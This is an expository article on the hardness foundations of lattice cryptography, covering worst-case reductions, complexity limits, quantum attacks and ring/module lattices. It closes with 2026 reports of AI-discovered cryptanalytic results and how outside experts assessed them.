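|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regev | Quantum | GapSVP and SIVP | n | More than 2√n/α |
| Peikert, large modulus | Classical | GapSVP | n | At least 2ⁿ |
| Peikert, small modulus | Classical | GapSVP with a better basis supplied | n | Slightly more than √n |
| Brakerski and colleagues | Classical | GapSVP | About √n | A fixed power of n |

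The loss in dimension probably comes from the proof and not from LWE. Brakerski and colleagues show that the hardness of LWE depends essentially on n·log₂ q, the number of bits in the secret. For example, LWE with a single secret number modulo 2ⁿ is about as hard as LWE in dimension n with a modulus that is a power of n. LWE in dimension n with Peikert's modulus of 2ⁿ is about as hard as LWE in dimension n² with a small modulus. Regev's theorem shows that this n²-dimensional LWE problem is as hard for quantum computers as problems on n²-dimensional lattices, but Peikert's classical proof shows only that LWE with his modulus is as hard as problems on n-dimensional lattices.

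Because of this loss, even if GapSVP takes time exponential in the lattice dimension, the classical theorem shows only that LWE in dimension n takes time exponential in √n. Aggarwal and Jin (2026), in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD*, call the standard reductions to LWE "notoriously lossy" for this kind of reason.

### The missing classical reduction from SIVP

A full classical counterpart of Regev's theorem would have to start from n-dimensional lattices, include SIVP, and work for LWE in dimension n with a modulus that is a fixed power of n. Brakerski and colleagues trace both remaining gaps to the missing loop. Without it, Peikert's reduction can't shorten its samples, which causes the loss in dimension, and it doesn't output any vectors, which SIVP requires. The lack of a result for SIVP is especially serious for ideal lattices, where GapSVP is easy and only problems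 like SIVP can support a guarantee.

Regev sees no reason why a classical version should be impossible, although he tried for several years to find one. Brakerski and colleagues also think it natural to expect one, but they take seriously the possibility that none exists. A classical algorithm might solve LWE with a small modulus in time 2^√n, up to a constant in the exponent. Such an algorithm wouldn't contradict their theorem, because the theorem would only turn it into a 2^√n-time algorithm for GapSVP in dimension √n, which is no faster than known algorithms. Combined with Regev's theorem, however, it would give a quantum algorithm that solves n-dimensional lattice problems in about 2^√n steps, which would be a major advance. They consider this "not entirely unreasonable", since Kuperberg found a quantum algorithm with a similar running time for a related problem.

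The gap remained in late 2026. *SVP∞ Is NP-Hard for Power-of-two Cyclotomic Ideals* (2026) lists the known reductions to LWE, and all the classical ones for general lattices start from GapSVP. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026), which derives pseudorandomness from worst-case lattice problems, still relies on Regev's theorem, so it gives only quantum algorithms for GapSVP and SIVP.

Much of the recent work uses the quantum half as an algorithm instead of trying to remove it. The noise in the quantum half is in superposition, which may make erasing the register easier than solving ordinary LWE. If the register can be erased efficiently for some parameters, the Fourier transform yields short vectors without an assumed LWE solver. *Worst-Case Quantum Algorithm for Optimal Polynomial Intersection Beyond Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2026) recounts how Chen, Liu and Zhandry used this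 idea to solve a version of SIS that limits the largest entry of the solution. No efficient classical algorithm was known for their parameters at the time, but researchers have since found some, according to *On the Quantum Equivalence between S|LWE⟩ and ISIS* (2025). Those algorithms solve particular SIS instances directly, so they don't show how to use an arbitrary LWE solver classically.

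## How hard the worst-case lattice problems are

Ajtai's and Regev's theorems guarantee security only if no efficient algorithm solves the worst-case lattice problems, and nobody has proved this. The plausibility of this assumption depends on the approximation factor γ, because GapSVP is NP-hard for very small factors and easy for exponentially large ones.

| Factor γ | GapSVP in dimension n |
|---|---|
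| 1 | The fastest algorithm with a proven running time takes about 2ⁿ steps |
| Up to n^(c/log log n) | NP-hard |
| √(n/log n) and above | Not NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses |
| √n and above | In both NP and coNP |
| About n (SIS) | About 2^(n/2) steps |
| About n^1.5 (Regev's encryption) | About 2^(0.4n) steps |
| About 2^√n | About 2^√n steps |
| About 2^(n·log log n/log n) | Polynomial time |

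In the second row, c is a positive constant. The exponent c/log log n tends to zero as n grows, so the factor eventually falls below every fixed positive power of n, including √n. The proofs for SVP use randomised reductions from NP-complete problems. For factors that grow with n, these reductions take longer than polynomial time, so "NP-hard" is slightly too strong a term there.

*Worst-Case to Average-Case Hardness of LWE*, by Aggarwal, Leong and Veliche, gives the best proven running time for an approximation factor of nᵃ in dimension n as about 2^(n/(a+1)). In dimension 500, that is about 2²⁵⁰ steps for a factor of n and 2²⁰⁰ for a factor of n^1.5. Attackers use faster algorithms whose running times are unproven, but these also take exponential time.

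Larger approximation factors take less time to achieve. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, describes a trade-off due to Schnorr in which 2^√n steps achieve a factor of 2^√n, ignoring logarithms. In dimension n = 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while n^1.5 is only a million. Lowering the factor to a fixed power of n makes the running time exponential again.

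Another measure of hardness is how often a polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. A simple method based on LLL finds a shortest vector with probability about 2^(−n²/4), and better preprocessing raises this to about 2^(−n²/log n), up to a constant in the exponent. Aggarwal and colleagues conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does substantially better, even for approximation factors that are a fixed power of n.

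### Proving that a lattice has no short vector

GapSVP is in NP for every factor, because a short vector proves that λ₁ is at most 1. Proving that a lattice has no short vector looks much harder. Problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs form the class coNP. Nobody has found such proofs for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exist, and so that NP ≠ coNP.

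For large factors, the proof uses the dual lattice. As we saw with Ajtai's theorem, n independent dual vectors of length at most D show that λ₁ is at least 1/D. By Banaszczyk's theorem, λ₁ times the dual lattice's λₙ is at most n. So if λ₁ is greater than n, the dual has n independent vectors shorter than 1, and anyone given these vectors can verify that λ₁ exceeds 1. GapSVP with factor n is therefore in coNP.

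In 1998 Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser reached a factor of about √(n/log n) by replacing the written proof with an interactive one. Their protocol uses the same test as Peikert's classical reduction, with an all-powerful prover in place of the LWE solver. The verifier adds a random offset of length up to γ/2 to a lattice point and sends the result to the prover, who has to name the original point. The prover can always do this if λ₁ is greater than γ. If λ₁ is at most 1, the balls of radius γ/2 around neighbouring lattice points overlap, and the prover has to guess when the result falls in an overlap.

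In dimension 100 with γ = 10, two balls with centres at distance 1 share 31% of their volume, so the prover is wrong at least 15% of the time. With γ = 2, they share less than a ten-millionth of their volume, so the verifier would almost never catch a false claim.

In 2004, Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev replaced the interactive proof with a written one, for a slightly larger factor of about √n. Their proof is a list of dual vectors w drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As in Regev's reduction, the average of cos(2π⟨w, x⟩) over the list indicates how close x is to the lattice. To confirm that a target is far from the lattice, the verifier checks that the average is small at the target and that it can't be that small near the lattice. A standard reduction converts questions about short vectors into questions about distance to a lattice.

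A problem in both NP and coNP can't be NP-hard unless the two classes are equal. Lattice cryptography uses approximation factors of about n and above, at which the lattice problems are in both classes, so it doesn't rest on NP-hardness. Being in both classes doesn't show that a problem is easy or that it is hard. Factoring, phrased as a yes-or-no question, is also in both. Nobody has found an efficient classical algorithm for it, but Peter Shor found an efficient quantum one.

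### Why NP-hardness is difficult to use

A better version of Ajtai's reduction might lower the approximation factor to one at which GapSVP is NP-hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, call this conceivable, but they prove a limit on non-adaptive reductions, a large class in which no oracle query depends on the answer to another. If such a reduction led from an NP-complete problem to an average-case problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, so almost certainly none exists.

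The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP. An NP problem is to decide whether some certificate passes a check, and a coNP problem is to decide whether every candidate passes. Higher levels alternate the two, as in deciding whether White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a winning move. If the hierarchy collapsed, further alternations beyond some level would add no new problems. Most complexity theorists consider a collapse about as unlikely as NP = coNP.

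The proof turns the reduction into a method for proving "no" answers. It builds on a simpler case that Feigenbaum and Fortnow settled in 1993, in which every question the reduction sends to the oracle is a uniformly random instance. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The verifier could check this by running the reduction, but she has no oracle, so she asks the prover to answer the questions instead.

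1. She runs the reduction 10,000 times with fresh randomness. If each run asks 10 questions, she sends the prover 100,000 questions.
2. The prover answers them all and attaches a certificate to every "yes". This is possible because the average-case problem is in NP. The prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes".
3. The verifier knows in advance that, say, 30% of random instances have the answer "yes". She expects about 30,000 of them and rejects if the count is more than 1,000 too low.

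The prover can tell about 1,000 lies without being caught, and each lie spoils at most one run. About 9,000 runs therefore receive only true answers, so most runs give the right result. If the original problem is NP-complete, its "no" answers have checkable proofs. The verifier needs one number in advance for each input length, so the conclusion is slightly weaker than NP = coNP, but it still implies that the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

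Bogdanov and Trevisan allow questions that aren't uniformly random. The share of "yes" answers may then depend on the formula, so the verifier has to estimate that share. She hides one real question at a random position among many random instances. The prover can't tell which question is the real one and can give only a few false answers without being caught, so the answer to the real question is probably correct.

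The verifier can't hide questions that the reduction generates far too often, because the prover would recognise them. But there are few such questions, and the reduction has to work with any oracle that is right on most instances, including one that answers "no" to all the overused questions, so the verifier can fill in those answers herself. She needs the prover's help to work out which questions are overused, and this takes up much of the proof.

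The theorem also covers reductions to inverting a one-way function or breaking public-key encryption, but not adaptive reductions. An adaptive reduction needs a new round of conversation for each set of questions, and no collapse would follow from it because theorists showed around 1990 that long conversations can already prove "no" answers to NP-complete problems.

Ajtai's reduction and its successors are adaptive, because each round builds its queries from the short vectors found in the previous round. They fall short of NP-hardness because their worst-case problems are in coNP, not because of the theorem, which doesn't cover adaptive reductions. An adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem remains possible, as does a reduction that uses the solver's internal workings.

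### Obfuscation as a general reduction

Ilango and Lombardi (2025) propose program obfuscation as a general worst-case to average-case reduction. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its outputs. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

Komargodski and colleagues showed in 2014 how this helps. Let Z be a circuit that outputs 0 on every input. The average-case problem is to find, given a random obfuscation of Z, random bits that make the obfuscator turn Z into that obfuscation. Suppose there is an efficient solver for this problem. Given any circuit C of the same length as Z, we want to know whether some input makes C output 1, which is an NP-complete question. We obfuscate C and give the result to the solver.

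- If C never outputs 1, it behaves exactly like Z. The solver can't tell the difference, so it succeeds as often as usual.
- If C outputs 1 on some input, so does the obfuscated version. No random bits could have produced it from Z, so the solver must fail.

A solver for random obfuscations of a single program therefore decides the question for every circuit. The reduction is non-adaptive, but it doesn't collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider reductions that work with every oracle, and this one works only with efficient solvers. An oracle with unlimited computing time could tell the obfuscations of C and Z apart and answer differently on them.

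Ilango and Lombardi use obfuscation to preserve nearly all of the worst-case hardness. They assume an obfuscator that is secure against subexponential-time attackers. Under this assumption, they prove that if finding an input that makes a circuit output 1 takes nearly brute-force time in the worst case, then it takes nearly as long on some distribution of circuits that can be sampled efficiently. To get public-key encryption with comparably strong security, they also assume that proving that no such input exists takes nearly brute-force time, even for someone who can guess the best proof.

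This route offers NP-hardness but requires an obfuscator, a much stronger tool than lattice cryptography needs. The known obfuscators also rest on average-case assumptions, so a designer would still have to trust that a problem is hard on the distribution someone chose.

### Quantum attacks on general lattices

At the factors that cryptography uses, the main evidence for hardness is that nobody has found a fast algorithm. Several researchers have recently tried to find a quantum one. (Lattices with extra algebraic structure have their own attacks.)

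In April 2024, Chen published and then withdrew a quantum algorithm meant to solve LWE when the errors are small enough compared with the modulus, and so to approximate lattice problems within a factor of about n^4.5 on every lattice. Aaronson (2024) pointed out in *That IACR preprint* that the best factor anyone had reached in polynomial time was exponential in n.

Chen's algorithm repeated a nine-step quantum procedure. Each repetition was supposed to produce one exact linear equation in the secret and the errors, and after enough repetitions, Gaussian elimination would have found the secret. Step 9 relied on the amplitudes of a quantum state repeating at regular intervals, which they don't. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick found the mistake independently, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*. On 18 April Chen added a note saying that the step "contains a bug, which I don't know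 how to fix" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*).

Even a correct version of Chen's algorithm would not have affected the guarantee for Regev's encryption scheme, because an algorithm for a factor of n^4.5 doesn't solve the problem for n^1.5. It also would not have broken Kyber, an encryption scheme that was then on its way to becoming a US standard. Chen estimated that, for errors as small as Kyber's, the algorithm would need a modulus of at least about n². For n = 768 that is about 590,000, but Kyber's modulus is only 3,329.

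Another line of attack uses the dihedral coset problem, in which the task is to find a fixed secret s from a supply of quantum samples. Each sample is an equal superposition of (0, x) and (1, x + s) modulo N, with a new random x each time. With N = 17 and s = 5, one sample might combine (0, 3) and (1, 8). Measuring it returns only one of the two pairs, which on its own gives no information about s.

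Regev showed in 2002 that an efficient algorithm for this problem would also solve lattice problems. Greg Kuperberg's algorithm solves it in 2^√(log N) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. But Regev's reduction needs N to be around 2^(n²), so the running time is exponential in n, no better than classical lattice algorithms.

*A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a variant that is equivalent to LWE when the number of samples is limited. In this variant, s and x are vectors modulo q, and a sample can combine more than two terms, such as x, x + s and x + 2s. The algorithm works when q is a power of two. It first reduces every sample to two terms, then combines n + 1 samples modulo q into one sample modulo q/2, and repeats the combining step until the modulus is 2. Each final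 sample reveals whether a known combination of the secret's entries is even or odd, so about n of them determine the last bit of every entry.

The running time is about n^(log₂ q), up to a constant in the exponent. This is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows slightly faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows at the same rate. For n = 100 and q = 8,192, a single final sample requires about 10²⁴ initial ones.

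The known reduction from LWE produces too few samples, at most about q/(√n·‖e‖), where ‖e‖ is the length of the error vector. With the errors of Regev's encryption scheme, this is two or three samples at n = 100, ignoring constant factors. Getting many more would require errors so small that LWE is already easy. Bai and colleagues note that an extension to moduli pᵗ, with p a fixed power of n, would need far fewer rounds, so it would run in polynomial time and break LWE.

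In a preliminary draft dated 31 July 2026, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, Simon claims to solve the original problem. Regev's earlier polynomial-time algorithm used an oracle for subset sum, the knapsack problem behind Merkle and Hellman's system, to erase leftover bits that would otherwise spoil the final measurement.

Simon instead divides the bits into small groups, transforms and measures them, and keeps the groups in which every result is zero. He argues that the discarded groups affect both possible values of the final bit almost equally. His algorithm is also meant to tolerate a small share of faulty samples, which the reduction from lattices inevitably produces.

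The claimed quantum algorithm approximates SVP to within a factor of √n times a power of log n, which is smaller than every factor in Ajtai's and Regev's theorems and their improvements. If the claim is right, Ajtai's theorem would give no security guarantee against quantum attackers, and Regev's would give none against classical attackers either, because his reduction is quantum. The claim doesn't contradict any known NP-hardness result, since GapSVP is in coNP at that factor.

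The claim remains unproven. Simon only sketches the proof of one of the main lemmas, and his argument depends on the contributions to the final amplitudes not being huge and cancelling each other out. The Quantum Insider's *Amazon Researcher Claims Quantum Algorithm Could Challenge PQC Foundations* reported in August 2026 that independent experts had not yet checked the proof and would probably look hardest at these probability arguments. The draft does not present an attack on a deployed scheme or estimate the quantum computer needed.

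### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some lower bounds for lattice problems rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under ETH, there is a fixed δ > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

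Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs in October 2026 that ETH is false. He quotes the abstract of a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali. For every ε > 0, that proof gives a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps times a power of the formula's size, where the exponent of that power depends on ε. This leaves open whether P equals NP, because the algorithm still takes more than polynomial time.

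According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that it checked the proof a day later in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The version checked in Lean has a slightly weaker running time than the paper's, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that it still refutes ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They asked people not to treat their involvement as a certification.

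The complexity theorists Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a separate, 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively but credited the main ideas to themselves. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the refutations as claims on 3 December, after this proof had been posted. The separate proof and the Lean check together make an error unlikely, so ETH is very probably false.

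The lower bounds for approximation factors close to 1 lose their premise. Aggarwal and colleagues cite several papers that used variants of ETH to show that SVP and the problem of finding the nearest lattice point take time exponential in n, even to approximate within a factor slightly greater than 1. The usual variants all imply ETH, so they are false too. The lattice problems may still take exponential time, but these proofs no longer show it.

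The new 3-SAT algorithm would not give a faster lattice algorithm, because the proofs convert 3-SAT formulas into lattices and an attacker would need to convert lattices into formulas. Even after the best known polynomial-time preprocessing, specifying a shortest vector takes on the order of n²/log n bits. A formula that describes the vector needs at least that many variables, so for any fixed ε, the 3-SAT algorithm would take longer than the 2ⁿ steps of existing lattice algorithms once n is large enough.

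The NP-hardness results also still hold. For the largest factors, they assume that NP-complete problems have no randomised algorithms that run in time 2^(n^δ) for every δ > 0, and an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps is far too slow to refute that. Ilango and Lombardi's brute-force assumption still holds for circuits with many more gates than inputs, because converting a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for each gate.

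Nobody had derived the hardness of GapSVP at a factor of n from ETH, so the guarantees in lattice cryptography do not lose an assumption. But for about 25 years, most researchers believed ETH largely because nobody had found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, and they believe lattice problems are hard for much the same reason.

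## Ring and module lattices, where the worst case covers fewer lattices

Regev's encryption scheme has large public keys because they consist mostly of random vectors. Practical schemes avoid this by using structured matrices, which can be fully described by a few numbers. These schemes also have worst-case theorems, but the theorems cover only lattices with the same structure.

### A matrix from one polynomial

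The structure comes from multiplying polynomials. Take polynomials with four coefficients and multiply them under the rule x⁴ = −1, so that any term pushed past x³ returns at the bottom with its sign changed. Let a = 4 + 7x + 10x² + 2x³, with coefficients modulo 17. Multiplying by x gives 4x + 7x² + 10x³ + 2x⁴. The last term is −2, or 15 modulo 17, so the coefficients are now (15, 4, 7, 10). Two more multiplications by x complete a matrix whose columns are a, x·a, x²·a and x³·a:

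| a | x·a | x²·a | x³·a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Multiplying a by a polynomial s is the same as multiplying this matrix by the coefficients of s. For s = 1 − x² + x³, you add the first and last columns and subtract the third, which gives (7, 16, 4, 16). The matrix has 16 entries, but the first column determines the rest. In dimension n, you can store a structured matrix as n numbers instead of n², and fast polynomial multiplication takes about n·log n steps instead of n².

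Adding the errors (0, 1, −1, 0) to the product gives (7, 0, 3, 16). Each row of the matrix, with the matching entry of this vector, is an LWE sample for the secret (1, 0, −1, 1), so one pair of polynomials replaces four samples.

An encryption scheme can use a single such pair as its public key. With n = 128 and 14-bit numbers, the key takes 448 bytes, compared with hundreds of kilobytes in Regev's scheme. A ciphertext is also a pair of polynomials and carries one message bit per coefficient, so each message bit takes 28 bits of ciphertext, while Regev's scheme needs well over a thousand.

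ML-KEM, the version of Kyber that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised, uses this kind of structure. In *Prepping for post-quantum*, Patton and Schwabe (2025) say that agreeing on a key with its middle version takes 2,272 bytes of traffic. That is still far more than the 64 bytes of a modern elliptic-curve exchange.

### Ring-SIS, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE

The polynomials form a ring, which means you can add, subtract and multiply them without leaving the set. Each polynomial has d coefficients, where d is a power of two called the degree of the ring. Multiplication follows the rule x^d = −1.

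- In Ring-SIS, you get random polynomials a₁, …, aₘ modulo q and have to find polynomials z₁, …, zₘ with small coefficients, not all zero, for which a₁z₁ + … + aₘzₘ = 0 modulo q. About log₂ q polynomials are enough to guarantee a solution, whereas plain SIS needs about n·log₂ q columns.
- In Ring-LWE, the secret is a polynomial s, and each sample consists of a random polynomial a and b = a·s + e modulo q, where e has small random coefficients. As with LWE, you either find s or distinguish the samples from random pairs.
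- In Module-LWE, the secret consists of k polynomials s₁, …, sₖ. Each sample contains k random polynomials and b = a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ + e.

The number k is the rank, and the secret has n = kd coefficients in total. Module-LWE of rank 1 is Ring-LWE. At degree 1 each polynomial is a single number, so Module-LWE becomes plain LWE.

### Ideal lattices and module lattices

A Ring-SIS solver accepts only structured matrices, so a reduction that uses the solver must start from a lattice whose points produce such matrices. To produce them, the lattice must have the same symmetry.

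An ideal lattice contains x·v whenever it contains v. In two dimensions, where x² = −1, multiplying by x turns (2, 1) into (−1, 2), a quarter turn. The lattice with basis (2, 1) and (−1, 2) is an ideal lattice. The example lattice from the earlier sections, with basis (2, 1) and (−1, 3), isn't, because it doesn't contain (−1, 2). A module lattice of rank k consists of vectors with k blocks of d coefficients, and whenever it contains a vector, it also contains the result of multiplying every block of that vector by x.

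Few lattices have this symmetry. Consider the lattices in four dimensions that contain exactly one in 17 of all whole-number points:

| Kind of lattice | Degree d | Rank k | Number of such lattices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Module | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Any | 1 | 4 | 5,220 |

The gap widens quickly. In 256 dimensions, about 10⁹⁹¹ lattices contain exactly one in 7,681 whole-number points, and 256 of them are ideal lattices.

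The symmetry also makes GapSVP with a factor of √d easy on ideal lattices. If an ideal lattice contains one in N whole-number points, λ₁ lies between N^(1/d) and √d · N^(1/d), so computing N is enough to solve the problem. For the lattice with basis (2, 1) and (−1, 2), N is 5, which puts λ₁ between 2.24 and 3.16, and its actual value is 2.24. Computing N doesn't find a short vector, so reductions for ideal lattices have to start from a search problem. Finding one short vector v is enough, because v, x·v, x²·v and so on are d independent vectors of the same length. SVP and SIVP are therefore nearly the same problem on ideal lattices, which isn't known for lattices in general.

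### What each reduction covers

Daniele Micciancio gave the first such reduction in 2002. His ring used the rule xⁿ = 1, so coefficients wrap around without changing sign, and the corresponding lattices are cyclic. He proved that inverting a Ring-SIS function on random inputs is at least as hard as approximating SIVP to within a fixed power of n on every cyclic lattice.

The function is one-way under that assumption, but finding collisions is easy. Under the rule x⁴ = 1, multiplying a polynomial by 1 + x + x² + x³ makes every coefficient equal to the sum of the original coefficients. For a = 4 + 7x + 10x² + 2x³ that sum is 23, or 6 modulo 17, so the product is (6, 6, 6, 6). If a second polynomial's coefficients add up to 11, its product is (11, 11, 11, 11), and the two products cancel modulo 17. The attacker needs to solve one equation modulo q instead of n. In 2006 Peikert and Alon Rosen,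 and independently Vadim Lyubashevsky and Micciancio, showed how to choose rings that prevent this attack. With the rule xⁿ = −1 and n a power of two, finding collisions is as hard as finding short vectors in every ideal lattice of the ring.

Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved the counterpart of Regev's theorem for Ring-LWE in 2010. A solver for search Ring-LWE yields a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in every ideal lattice of the ring, at most a fixed power of n times as long as the shortest. They run Regev's loop inside one ideal lattice and multiply the target and the lattice sample as polynomials instead of taking their inner product, so each lattice sample gives a complete Ring-LWE sample.

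The same paper reduces the search problem to the decision problem when q is a prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2d. For example, q = 17 works when d = 4, and the roots of x⁴ + 1 modulo 17 are 2, 8, 9 and 15. The values of the secret at these roots determine it, so you can guess them one at a time, as you guess the entries of an LWE secret. A decision solver might help with only one root, say 2. But if you replace x by x³ in every polynomial, the value of the new secret at 2 is the value of the old one at 8, and x⁵ and x⁷ reach the other two roots. These substitutions only rearrange the coefficients of the errors and change some signs, so the errors stay small. A 2017 proof by Peikert, Regev and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz removed the condition on q.

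Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé extended both kinds of theorem to modules in 2015. A solver for Module-SIS can be used to find short independent vectors in every module lattice of rank k over the ring, and a solver for Module-LWE can be used to do the same with a quantum computer. The class of lattices covered grows with the rank.

In these theorems, the random problem differs in form from the worst-case one. A November 2025 preprint on the average hardness of SIVP for module lattices, by Koen de Boer, Aurel Page, Radu Toma and Benjamin Wesolowski, instead gives a random self-reduction. It turns any module lattice of a fixed rank into uniformly random module lattices of the same rank, and the approximation factor worsens by a fixed power of the dimension. The proof assumes the extended Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Earlier work had achieved this only for ideal lattices.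 These form a group, and a random walk spreads evenly over it, as multiplying by random powers does for discrete logarithms. Module lattices of higher rank don't form a group, so de Boer and colleagues had to prove by other means that the walk spreads out fast enough. Like the reduction for discrete logarithms, theirs stays inside one fixed structure, so if a particular ring is weak, its random module lattices are weak too.

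### Quantum algorithms for ideal lattices

In some ideal lattices, every vector is a multiple of a single ring element, called a generator. Quantum computers can find generators efficiently, but these may be very long. Multiplying a generator by a unit (a ring element with an inverse in the ring) gives another generator of the same lattice. To get a short vector, you have to find a unit that makes the product short.

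For example, in the ring of numbers a + b√2 with whole a and b, suppose the quantum computer returns the generator 181 + 128√2. The number 1 + √2 is a unit in this ring, because multiplying it by −1 + √2 gives 1. The ratio between the sizes of 181 + 128√2 and 181 − 128√2 is about 18,700. Each factor of 1 + √2 multiplies such a ratio by about 5.83, so 18,700 corresponds to about 5.58 factors. Rounding to 6 and dividing the generator by (1 + √2)⁶, which is 99 + 70√2, leaves the smaller generator −1 + 2√2.

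A ring of degree d has nearly d/2 independent units, and rounding all of them leaves a larger error. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Peikert and Regev analysed this rounding in 2016, and Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski extended the method in 2017 to ideal lattices without a single generator. Under plausible number-theoretic assumptions, a quantum computer can find vectors in these lattices within a factor of about 2^√n of the shortest in polynomial time, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The known algorithms for general lattices take about 2^√n steps to reach the same factor.

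This did not break Ring-LWE, for two reasons. First, its theorem assumes hardness only for approximation factors that are a fixed power of n, and 2^√n is much larger. At n = 1,024, 2^√n is about four billion, while n^1.5 is 32,768. Second, Ring-LWE is a problem on a module lattice of rank 2, not on an ideal lattice. Finding a short secret s from a and b = a·s + e means finding a point near a target in the lattice of pairs (u, v) with v = a·u modulo q. No single element generates this lattice, so there is no generator to shorten.

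Bambury, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adelic reduction of module lattices*, agree that the ideal-lattice techniques don't seem to apply directly at rank 2 or above. They give reductions that find short vectors in module lattices using a solver for ideal lattices, but in one example both the running time and the approximation factor are subexponential in the degree. In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo claimed to have extended the ideal-lattice attack to break ML-KEM. The cryptographer Thomas Espitau objected that Luo's algorithm outputs a single ring element, while a short vector in a module consists of several ring elements.

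Symmetry can help classical attackers too. HAWK, a signature scheme and former candidate for standardisation, relies on it being hard to find the transformation between two versions of the same module lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry of HAWK's lattice to halve the effective key size. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. The attack still takes exponential time and applies only to HAWK, which its developer withdrew from the competition. The researchers ran demonstration code for the attack, so this result is easier to check than most claims about quantum algorithms.

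### The papers of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography and attributed the results to unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, including some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial under a particular way of scaling the problem. Earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices did not apply to these problems.

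The fullest outside assessment comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 researchers formed that month. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) lists Micciancio, Peikert, Lyubashevsky and Stephens-Davidowitz among the members, so the group included several people who had proved the theorems in question.

IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the group concluded that quantum security grows much more slowly than previously thought when designers enlarge a scheme by raising the ring degree. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank instead, and the group's warning doesn't apply to that kind of scaling. At degree 1, raising the rank is the same as increasing the dimension of plain LWE. An algorithm whose running time grew quasi-polynomially with the rank at every degree would therefore also break plain LWE, and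 Anthropic reports no such attack.

At the sizes in use, the new algorithm is far slower than existing attacks. The group calls the amount of computation it needs "galactic" and says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of quantum bits, but the other accounts of the group's statement give it as a number of operations.

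A quasi-polynomial algorithm can be slower than an exponential one until d is very large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(d/2) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ d)⁴). At d = 256, log₂ d is 8, so the new attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps, compared with 2¹²⁸ for the old one. The new attack becomes faster only at some d between 131,072 and 262,144. Its advantage then grows without limit, and a theorem about running time for large d describes this range.

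The group expects someone to improve the attack soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group's main question is whether improvements could ever make the actual standards easier to break. Researchers NPR interviewed disagreed about how much to worry. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the group, said the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Scott Aaronson feared that the attack points to a weakness that later technology could exploit, given how quickly AI is advancing in mathematics.

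### Who checked what

Anthropic is the only source for the claims that its unreleased models found the results, that its own tests failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat, and that it found no better classical or quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Its failure to find such an attack is some evidence against one, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

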